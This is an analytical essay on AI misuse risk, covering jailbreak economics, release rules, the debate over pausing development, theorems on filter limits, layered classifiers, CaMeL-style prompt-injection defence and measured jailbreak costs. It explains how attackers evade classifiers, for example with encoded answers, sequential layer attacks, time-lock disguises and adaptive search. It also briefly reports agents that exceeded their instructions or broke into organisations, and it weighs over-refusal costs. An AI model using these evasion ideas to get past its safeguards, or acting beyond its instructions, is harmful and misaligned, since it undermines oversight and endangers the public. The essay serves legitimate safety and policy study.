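The two factors are not equally easy to change, though. If a developer simulated attacks chosen at random from those it expects, about 150 failed attacks in a row would show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2 percent get through. Showing that fewer than 0.4 percent get through would take about 750. At seven hours of expert work per attack, 750 attacks would take more than 5,000 hours. Another fivefold increase in uplift would require five times as many hours. At some point the developer may have strong enough safeguards but be unable to prove it.

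Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the people who get past the safeguards are probably more skilled than the rest. If the model helps skilled attackers more than it helps the average attacker, the true harm is higher than the formula's estimate. If skilled attackers hardly need the model's help, the true harm is lower.

### When one jailbreak works for everyone

The calculation is most wrong when attackers share what they find, because their chances of getting past the safeguards are then no longer separate. If one person publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone can use it at once, and the chance of success jumps from 2 percent towards 100 percent. In the invented example, expected harm from the old model rises from $1 billion to as much as $50 billion a year.

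If a jailbreak completely defeats the safeguards, the new model's risk rises to as much as $250 billion a year, even though its stronger safeguards had kept its ordinary risk equal to the old model's. Improving the safeguards from 2 percent to 0.4 percent makes no difference in that case.

The harm depends on how long the jailbreak keeps working. At $50 billion a year, it takes about a week to add $1 billion of expected harm, which doubles the old model's total for the year. The new model reaches the same point in about a day and a half. A developer that trains a more powerful model must therefore detect and fix jailbreaks faster, as well as let fewer attackers through. This supports the continuous testing that Clymer and colleagues recommend, and making the speed of repair part of the condition for release. The conditions should also be much stricter for published weights, because the developer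 can never repair them.

These are worst cases, because many of the 1,000 people would not hear of the jailbreak in time, and a second safeguard such as account monitoring might still stop some of them. But news of an easy method could also increase the number of attempts by attracting people who would otherwise never have tried.

### Who judges, and with what numbers

Companies currently assess their own safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group assesses whether the company's safeguards are sufficient, but its leadership makes the final decision. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the company uses outside testers when it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all and notes that Amodei was proposing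 rules for a race that his own company was winning.

Amodei largely concedes the point. Stanton quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. He proposes to address this with the embedded evaluators and a government power to block releases. The power to block matters more, because evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to embarrass it. Without that power, the company can release a model even after an evaluator reports that its safeguards are inadequate.

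Competition can also weaken the thresholds. OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, a clause that has drawn criticism (Fortune, 2025). To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the release has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

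The clause has some logic. Uplift depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere, so a rival's unprotected model does reduce the harm that one more model adds. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard and the others only have to do slightly better. The conditions in the clause keep companies from dropping safeguards entirely, but they don't stop companies from gradually weakening them. A law that applied to every developer would prevent this, at least in the countries that passed it.

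Nobody knows how many people would try to build a biological weapon with an AI model, or how much the model would help them. If each of the four inputs in the example could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about $12 million to $81 billion a year. A company that wanted to release its model could choose values within that range that favor release without lying.

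Comparisons between models are more reliable than estimates of total risk. The requirement to go from 2 percent to 0.4 percent follows from the fivefold increase in uplift. It doesn't depend on how many attackers there are or how much damage each could do, as long as both stay the same. A regulator could therefore require safeguards to improve at least in proportion to uplift without agreement on the total risk. It would still have to measure the increase in uplift and decide that the existing model's risk was acceptable.

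## The case for continuing and treating manipulation as a security problem

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that people will always be able to misuse a capable model, just as they can misuse a computer, and that the main defences belong wherever the misuse would do damage. They think that people who want to halt AI development, or to place conditions on it, are mostly wrong to concentrate on what a model can do and how hard it is to manipulate. In their view, manipulation is a security problem that society can manage while development continues. Neither sells AI models, though Kapoor is a fellow at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open-source AI.

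### What the model can't see

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses phishing emails, which trick people into opening something harmful, as its main example. A typical phishing email contains an urgent deadline and a request to open an attachment, as do many honest emails. The harm is in the attachment, which the model isn't given, so the only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing any emails.

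As a hypothetical example, suppose people ask a model for a million emails of this kind, and 1,000 of the requests come from criminals. If the criminals word their requests just as honest people do, a filter that refuses 90 percent of the criminals' requests will also refuse 90 percent of everyone else's. It would block about 899,000 honest requests to stop 900 harmful ones.

For any filter that sees only the request,

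share of harmful requests caught − share of harmless requests blocked ≤ d

where d is the total variation distance, a measure of how much the two sets of requests differ. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. For emails, d is close to 0. For complete bomb designs it is much higher, because few people have an innocent reason to ask. An attacker can lower d by asking for the work in pieces, as the espionage group did.

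Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to giving a model more context, such as the user's search history, because it breaks the basic security rule that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. A model that holds everyone's private data is a better target for thieves.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, criminals could still misuse a model that nobody could jailbreak, which is a problem for any rule that ties release only to jailbreak resistance. But this doesn't show that development should continue. Someone who favours a halt could agree and conclude that dangerous abilities are even harder to make safe than developers think. Narayanan and Kapoor also need to show that defences outside the model can cope with such misuse.

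Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. The two sides still disagree about how many exceptions there are. Narayanan and Kapoor also say their argument applies less strongly to prompt injection, where the user's wishes are clear but the model follows someone else's. A better model could correct that fault.

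### Defending the places where attacks land

Email providers already scan messages for suspicious links, and browsers warn people about malicious sites. Narayanan and Kapoor want to strengthen defences like these, and to make it harder for would-be bioterrorists to buy dangerous materials and equipment. Probably the best reason to invest in such measures is that they help no matter which model an attacker uses, even an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

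Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) defended this approach in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) had concluded that AI isn't a normal technology, partly because even developers don't know what abilities will emerge, and that this could justify "extraordinary" rules to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a restriction needs more justification if the harm is only anticipated, if the burden falls on people who didn't cause it, or if officials bypass normal lawmaking. They don't reject every measure. Voluntary testing before release needs relatively little justification by these criteria, and they think it could give defenders time to prepare.

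Supporters of continued development argue largely from history. When worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) began spreading across the internet, companies improved their software and paid people to report flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. In the 1990s the US government did restrict exports of encryption software, and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and executive action later undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

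Their closest precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. For years, fuzzers have been far better than people at finding some kinds of flaws, and anyone can download one. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems.

The precedent is weaker than it looks, because a fuzzer only detects that something broke, and a skilled person then has to turn that into an attack. Anthropic estimates that in the espionage campaign, the agent did most of the work itself. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the earlier transitions did harm. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage, teenagers brought down leading websites, and government action might have reduced the harm.

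AI also helps defenders directly. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, the security expert Schneier (2026) reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos to find 271 flaws in Firefox and then fixed them. He expects automatically finding and fixing flaws to become a normal part of writing software. If developers trained models to refuse this work, defenders would lose a useful tool while determined attackers trained their own. Security researchers were among those who objected when the US government's order took Fable 5 away in June.

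### How far the comparison with ordinary software goes

Companies release ordinary software knowing it has flaws. They fix flaws as people find them, limit what each program can do, watch for intrusions and sometimes pay for the damage. These practices carry over to AI models to very different degrees.

Patching works less well for AI models than for ordinary software. In October 2026 Schneier wrote about serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and told readers to update at once. The update replaced the faulty code, so attacks that relied on it stopped working. A developer can retrain a model, which has no faulty line to replace, but Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that nobody can reliably predict a model's response to new inputs, even when they closely resemble its training examples. The developer therefore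 can't be sure that retraining will stop a reworded version of the attack. Updating a classifier is more like installing a patch, but a developer can do that only for a model it hosts.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a flaw in an AI system. Nobody wanted the faulty code in PHP, but defenders will pay for a model that can find weaknesses in software. A request to find them may read the same whether it comes from the software's owner or from someone planning a break-in. Blocking such requests would protect some owners from break-ins but leave others with undiscovered weaknesses in their software.

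Limiting permissions carries over much better. NIST recommends it, and Rescorla describes it as current best practice for agents. An email assistant that can summarise messages but can't send any will not forward a bank statement to a stranger, however well someone has hidden the instruction. But it also can't answer Ana's mail for her. Limiting permissions also protects people only from their own agents, not from an attacker who sets up an agent and gives it every permission it needs.

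Monitoring has an advantage over refusals because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each alone. An attack can also reveal what the earlier requests were for. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, including an open-weight one, to monitor and report misuse. They acknowledged in 2024 that companies disclosed too little for outsiders to tell how well monitoring worked. Monitoring also misses anyone who runs a model privately.

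Liability is the least developed of these practices. Software licences usually disclaim most of it, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that nobody has a good understanding of how to allocate it when someone misuses a model. They think developers should bear some of the costs because developers take the profits, but say no legal tool can enforce this. Downstream defences therefore leave others to pay for much of the protection. In their 2025 essay, they note that meatpacking and aviation companies stopped competing by cutting safety once regulators made them bear the cost of poor safety. AI developers don't yet face that pressure for most misuse, so continuing on current terms gives them too little reason to be careful.

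### Whether a pause would backfire

Some opponents of a pause think it would make AI more dangerous. Belrose (2023) argued this in *AI pause will likely backfire*, during the debate that followed the 2023 open letter. Belrose was then a researcher at EleutherAI, which publishes open models, and so had a stake in continued access to them. Belrose predicts that a pause would confine safety researchers to models like GPT-4, push development towards less careful places, and lead to a sudden jump in ability when it ended, partly because computing power would have built up in the meantime.

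Belrose's main concern is that a pause would limit feedback. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they need to watch it fail, correct it and try again. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on, and Belrose considers most of their theoretical work from that period a failure. A pause would bring back some of those conditions.

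Developments since then partly support this argument, because the Claude break-ins showed kinds of misbehaviour that researchers could not have studied in GPT-4. But how much a pause would hinder research depends on when it begins. A pause now would leave researchers with far more capable models than GPT-4 to study, and these still misbehave in ways nobody fully understands. The argument is also weaker for manipulation than for misalignment, as is Amodei's similar argument about 2023.

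Belrose also wrote that it was hard to imagine GPT-4 being much better aligned, and that people who cite jailbreaks as evidence of misalignment are confusing alignment with robustness. This is a good reply to MIRI's use of jailbreaks as evidence about alignment, because even the best people can be manipulated. Belrose adds that training a model to resist manipulation too strongly may teach it to treat users as enemies, and cites a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing Chat told a user that its rules mattered more than not harming them. However, the essay's general optimism about alignment looks premature now that models have attacked real organisations without being manipulated.

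The other part of the argument is about who would obey a pause. According to *Pause For Thought* (2023), an essay on the same debate, a badly enforced pause would mainly hold back the companies most concerned about safety. Anthropic later gave a similar reason for dropping its bar on training. Belrose expected that illegal laboratories would appear and that the least cautious researchers would work for companies in countries without a pause. These predictions remain untested because no government has imposed a general pause.

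A binding national law would answer part of this objection, but not the part about other countries. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes that the US pause first, use the time to negotiate an international agreement, and resume as slowly as it can if China refuses. Belrose would object to a global pause even if it worked, on the grounds that a body powerful enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

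OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Pauses Frontier RL Training as It Tightens Defenses* (2026). The pause made time for safety work and showed that a company can stop briefly for its own reasons, but two weeks at one company is little evidence of how a legal pause lasting years would work.

### Who opposes a slowdown in 2026

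Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2026 that delaying American model releases by even a month could weaken US leadership. According to *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*, an article by the software vendor Captain Compliance that draws on POLITICO's reporting, he also wants the government to see new abilities early so that it can secure critical systems. Meta competes with the companies that have called for a slower pace, and it was still investigating how one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems.

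Nvidia sells the chips that developers train models on, so it would lose sales in a slowdown. Its chief executive's advice in September was to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Justin Boitano, also of Nvidia, told POLITICO that the rest of the world would not slow down if the US did. Brad Medairy of Booz Allen, a government contractor, said he would prefer a global pause but that it was too late for one.

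President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). Joseph Alm of the Department of Homeland Security said of the AI companies, "We're not trying to slow them down", but added that they couldn't build "a Terminator factory". By then the administration had created a voluntary programme that lets companies submit models for security review 30 days before release.

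Apart from Zuckerberg's proposal for early access, these are mostly arguments about competition. They would apply equally to a model that nobody could manipulate, and they don't show that anyone can manage the consequences of manipulation. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) is more relevant. It rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI but argues that their policy conclusions may be correct, because the more abnormal AI is, the more important it is for defenders to keep up with attackers.

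### The charge that safety rules protect the leaders

Critics also suspect that leading companies want safety rules because the rules would hold back their rivals. Economists call this regulatory capture. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), reprinted from The Conversation, asks whether the companies are calling for a slowdown for safety or as a "strategic retreat". Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* warns that under heavy regulation, the best-connected companies gain power and innovation stagnates.

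Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for every company, so smaller companies spend a larger share of their revenue on it. If testing and documenting a model cost $20 million, a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue, while one with $100 million would spend 20 percent. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) argues that certifying entire AI systems, and recertifying them whenever they change, would affect which companies succeed for reasons only loosely related to technical merit. It favors policy that addresses the misuse of specific abilities instead.

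Narayanan and Kapoor add that concentrating AI in a few companies is a security risk. If thousands of applications run on one company's model, a single weakness affects all of them, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Windows. If fewer companies had leading models, fewer researchers would also have the deep access that safety work needs.

Whether a rule is good depends more on its design than on the motives of the companies that support or oppose it. The federal framework that the US was preparing in 2026 would probably cover only the most advanced systems, which would spare small companies but not a mid-sized company trying to catch up with the leaders.

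Some supporters of restraint share the suspicion. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), sees momentum for a slowdown but wants outside evaluation that companies can't capture for their own benefit. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thinks that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less actually changes, and wants governments to write enforceable rules. Fear of capture can therefore be a reason for governments to write the rules without the companies, as well as a reason to have fewer rules.

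### What people who would hold back reply

Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli wants companies to slow deployment until they have addressed such risks, while research continues. The comparison suits agents that exceed their instructions, as the OpenAI model in question did, and prompt injection, because in both cases the product fails an honest user. It suits phishing less well, because a model that writes emails for a criminal is doing what its user wants.

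A more general reply is that downstream defences take too long to build. Email filters took a couple of decades to become fairly good. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call US government efforts on resilience "underwhelming", and say that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. In *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough*, Ball (2026) and a co-author from the other political party, both of whom have advised presidents on AI, complain that Washington "lacks urgency". Rescorla, who considers AI far too powerful to abandon, thinks it currently favours attackers in cybersecurity and may for some time.

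Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, and argue from this that restrictions achieve little. But delaying the spread of dangerous abilities by even a few months would be valuable to a hospital that needs years to secure its systems. The delay helps much less if nobody uses it to strengthen the hospital's defences, which Kapoor and Narayanan fear will happen when governments rely on restrictions.

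Fixing a flaw also can't undo some of the harms it allowed. A patch protects people from later attacks, but it can't make stolen medical records private again, and an engineered disease could keep spreading after its makers were caught. The software industry's practice of releasing products first and fixing them later works only when society can bear the early losses.

Kapoor and Narayanan have a partial answer, because the defences they recommend against biological attacks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, act before anyone gets hurt. But these defences have to be in place before a model gives attackers substantial help. A developer that took this seriously would check the defences outside the company, as well as its own safeguards, before deciding when to release a model.

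## Can safeguards be made strong enough?

A developer that relies on its own safeguards needs to know how much it costs an attacker to get past them. Researchers have proved, under certain assumptions, that some attacks will always exist, but the case for holding a system back depends on whether attackers can afford one. In July 2026, testers put the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak at about $58 for one leading model and more than $14,000 for two others.

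### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf, Wies and colleagues proved that if a model has any chance at all of behaving badly, some prompt will bring the behaviour out. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = (1 − α)P₊ + αP₋

P is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, P₊ and P₋ are the text's probabilities under the good and bad sources, and α is the bad source's share of the mixture. Safety training makes α small.

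A prompt can shift this balance because every sentence in it is evidence about which source the text comes from. Suppose an attacker writes sentences typical of the bad source, and each one multiplies the odds in favour of that source by about e^β. After n sentences the odds are

α / (1 − α) × e^(βn)

which grows without limit, however small α was to begin with. To shrink the good source's share to ε, the attacker needs roughly

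n ≈ [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε)] / β

sentences. Take β = 0.5 and ε = 1 percent. If the bad source starts with a share of one in a million, the attacker needs about 37 sentences. If more safety training cuts that share to one in a trillion, the attacker needs about 64. In this example, making the bad behaviour a million times rarer forces the attacker to write fewer than 30 extra sentences.

The theorem applies only when α is above zero, so it doesn't cover a model that has lost the behaviour completely, but nobody knows how to remove a behaviour completely and reliably. The two sources must also remain distinguishable as the prompt gets longer, and the model must weigh the evidence as a mixture of the two would, which real models do only approximately. The theorem also assumes a model without classifiers checking its inputs or outputs.

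*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker could, in principle, disguise a harmful request so that a classifier used as a filter can't distinguish it from a harmless one. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which seal a message cryptographically so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. Because a company runs its filter on every request, the filter has to use much less computation than the model. An attacker could therefore seal a harmful request so that the model has enough computing power to open it but the filter doesn't.

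Ball, Gluch and colleagues show that if such puzzles are secure, there are models for which no efficient filter on prompts can work. They prove a similar result for filters on answers in one natural setting, and conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe.

A developer can weaken the assumption about computing power by using a larger classifier on suspicious requests, or by examining the model's internal state once the model has opened the message. The theorem also shows only that vulnerable models exist, not how hard it would be to attack any particular commercial system this way.

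A safeguard can be adequate even if there must be some way to defeat it. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, so a thief who can keep guessing will eventually find it. If the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, the thief's chance falls to 3 in 10,000. A filter can likewise be good enough if getting through it takes more money or skill than attackers have, or more failed attempts than they can make, and neither theorem rules this out.

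### How the layers work together

Companies that host their models usually combine refusal training with separate classifiers for requests and answers, and account monitoring. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends also monitoring the model's private reasoning and internal state. An attacker can ask for an encoded answer so that the classifier doesn't recognise it, but the model's reasoning may still be in plain language.

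If three layers of safeguards each miss 10 percent of attacks independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same 10 percent, the second and third layers add nothing. Real systems fall in between, and attackers can look for weaknesses in each layer separately. For *STACK*, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) built a model pipeline whose classifiers stopped every request for catastrophic help under conventional attacks. When they attacked its layers one after another, they succeeded on 71 percent of the requests.

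Extra layers of safeguards also protect a developer from its own mistakes. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asked OpenAI's newest model for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version refused only 2.1 percent of the requests with its biology classifiers switched off, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them in the same test. With its full safeguards on, GPT-6.2 Astra also refused every request, so an outsider could not have seen that the model itself almost never refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without classifiers.

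That test involved one kind of request, and SecureBio does not suggest that the early model would have helped with everything. But anyone who jailbroke the classifiers, or any trusted customer for whom OpenAI had switched them off, would have faced almost no other safeguards. Developers therefore need to test each layer separately as well as the finished product.

### The price honest users pay

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that follows how a prompt's internal representation changes as the model processes it. The detector catches 95 percent of jailbreaks when it wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless prompts, a rate researchers often use when reporting results.

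The detector would block too many harmless requests to be usable in a popular product. If 100 of every million requests were jailbreaks, it would catch 95 of them but also block about 50,000 harmless requests. When attackers knew how it worked and designed their prompts to evade it, it caught only 85 percent of jailbreaks. Even that rate was unusually high. An older detector that Zhang and colleagues tested caught almost none of the attacks designed against it. All of these tests used small models from 2023.

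Anthropic accepted many false alarms from Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to Opus 5, which knows less biology. An honest researcher gets a weaker answer instead of none, and an attacker gets less help. This is a sensible way to make frequent false alarms more tolerable, but it only works if the company has a weaker model that is still useful.

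The margin was evidently too wide for many users. In August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent, though it still barred risky work in areas such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic aimed to reduce false alarms, and the change did not necessarily let more attacks through. But tests from before August were run on a system with stricter blocks than the one people used afterwards.

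Developers do not always announce such changes as clearly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with a fixed set of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering the benign prompts rose from about 37 to 57 percent, while most other models' scores barely changed. A safety report from a model's launch can therefore go out of date even if the model keeps the same name.

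### What bans add

Account bans limit how often an attacker can try. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and leads to a ban with probability b. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is

p / (p + b)

Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a 10 percent chance of getting the account banned instead. An attacker with one account then has about a 9 percent chance of ever succeeding, whereas without bans they would almost certainly succeed eventually. But an attacker with ten accounts succeeds about 61 percent of the time, so how much bans help depends on how hard it is to open another account. Identity checks make this harder, but they also reduce everyone else's privacy somewhat.

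Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that Anthropic banned everyone it found misusing its models and is using what it learned to improve its safeguards. But a model may already have helped someone by the time a company bans them, so a ban is better at interrupting a long project than at preventing a single dangerous answer.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

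The most thoroughly documented classifiers are Anthropic's. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The company writes a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and forbid. A language model uses this list to generate many example requests and answers, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains its classifiers on them. One classifier reads the request, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the constitution and train new classifiers without retraining the main model.

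Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered rewards of up to $15,000. The 183 people who took part spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a single jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

A cheaper version was less secure. In a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86 percent succeeded against an unprotected model and 4.4 percent succeeded with the classifiers on. The classifiers raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7 percent. In February 2025, Anthropic put this version online and challenged the public to get through eight levels of questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four of them finished within a week, including one who had found a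 universal jailbreak.

The contrast suggests that some of the prototype's strength came from refusing so much. Automated tests can also mislead, since a 95 percent block rate on a fixed set of prompts did not predict how long the system would last against people who could study its replies and try something new.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement for its first classifiers. The first version checked answers in isolation, so an attacker could get a harmful answer that looked harmless without the question. The new classifiers read the question and answer together. To save money, a detector that needs very little computing screens all traffic using the model's internal signals, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. This takes about one-fortieth of the computing needed to run the more demanding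 kind of classifier on everything.

The new system refused only 0.05 percent of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. Anthropic therefore reduced the cost, the false refusals and the chance of a successful attack together, which is good evidence that safeguards can improve without making a model useless. But the evidence covers a few narrow subjects, mainly chemical and biological weapons, where honest users rarely need the forbidden answers, and in cybersecurity they often do need them.

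Hours of human testing don't show whether a safeguard can withstand automated attacks. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), by Davies and colleagues at UK AISI, reports an automated method that found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and also got past a classifier protecting GPT-5. The method set off the classifiers many times during its search. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns across many requests, since the finished jailbreak is hard to stop by examining one conversation at a time.

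### Keeping an agent's decisions away from untrusted text

Prompt injection allows a different kind of defence, because the user is honest and the system can distinguish the user's text from other text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a defence that doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

Suppose Ana asks her email assistant to find the plumber's invoice and forward it to her accountant. With CaMeL, the work goes like this:

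1. One model, which sees only Ana's request, writes a short program: search the messages, pick out the invoice, look up the accountant's address and send the invoice there.
2. A second model reads the messages and returns the invoice. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of information came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks it against a set of rules. One rule might forbid sending private documents to an address that came from a stranger's email.

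A hidden instruction in one of the messages can reach the second model, but that model can't change the program. Unlike a classifier, which gives a probability, this design guarantees that certain actions can't happen, as long as the rules are right and the software has no bugs.

CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test set for agents, with this guarantee, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. That is a fairly small loss for a company that needs the protection. The system has trouble when the right steps depend on the contents of a message. If Ana asks the assistant to do whatever her colleague asks for in the latest email, the first model can't write the program in advance. Someone also has to write the rules, and if the assistant keeps asking Ana to approve exceptions, she may start approving them without reading.

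CaMeL protects actions better than it protects information. A malicious email could still make the second model put a false amount or a pancake recipe into Ana's summary. The design also doesn't protect against jailbreaks, where the person giving the instructions is the attacker.

Defences that try to recognise or resist attacks have a poor record by comparison. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. This is a good reason to protect agents first by limiting what a manipulated model can do, with classifiers as an addition.

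### What testers have measured

UK AISI has jailbroken every system it tested, but the expert time it needed for biological requests rose about 40-fold, to more than seven hours, between two models released six months apart. Davies says his team concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a harmful project requires many exchanges with the model, so an attacker needs a method that works repeatedly. According to UK AISI, models answered nearly as accurately under the universal jailbreaks the team found as a similar model with no safeguards.

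The seven-hour figure is for one of the best-defended subjects on one of the best-defended models. UK AISI found it much easier to jailbreak models on subjects other than biology, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Even recent systems varied widely in how well they resisted jailbreaks, and some could be broken with basic techniques that anyone can look up.

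More capable models were not reliably harder to manipulate. UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how often attacks from a public contest succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for example if it understands a language or code that the classifier guarding it doesn't. UK AISI thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences, so companies can improve it.

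The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that Davies's expert team had recently got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Getting past the safeguards on the better-defended biology model had taken a similar time about a year earlier. The two results aren't directly comparable, because hacking misuse is harder to defend against and the testers had since gained experience.

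The clearest comparison between companies comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations on four leading models, and another 500 that an experienced tester put together. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. The researchers counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in one of these areas.

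| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

For cyberattacks alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). An expert's choices made a large difference against the weaker models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they raised the share of combinations that worked from under 2 percent to 46 percent. But none of the same expert's 500 combinations worked reliably on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

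The leaderboard's most useful result seems to be FAR.AI's point that other companies already use defences that would close the gaps it found. Whatever the theorems imply about perfect filters, two of the four companies had not yet matched their competitors' defences. Improvement can also be uneven. An expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model was no better in the other four areas.

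Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. This is a significant omission because these may be the attacks that still work on the best models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) applied four families of automated attack to 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost always failed, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive.

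Newer models have some published figures too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates how often a single jailbreak attempt gets harmful help. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, published these results in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

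If every attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.9 percent chance of success, 24 attempts would give an attacker even odds of getting at least one harmful answer about biological weapons. But requests vary in difficulty, and one harmful answer is much less than a universal jailbreak. These percentages can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures without knowing how many requests must succeed for an attack to work.

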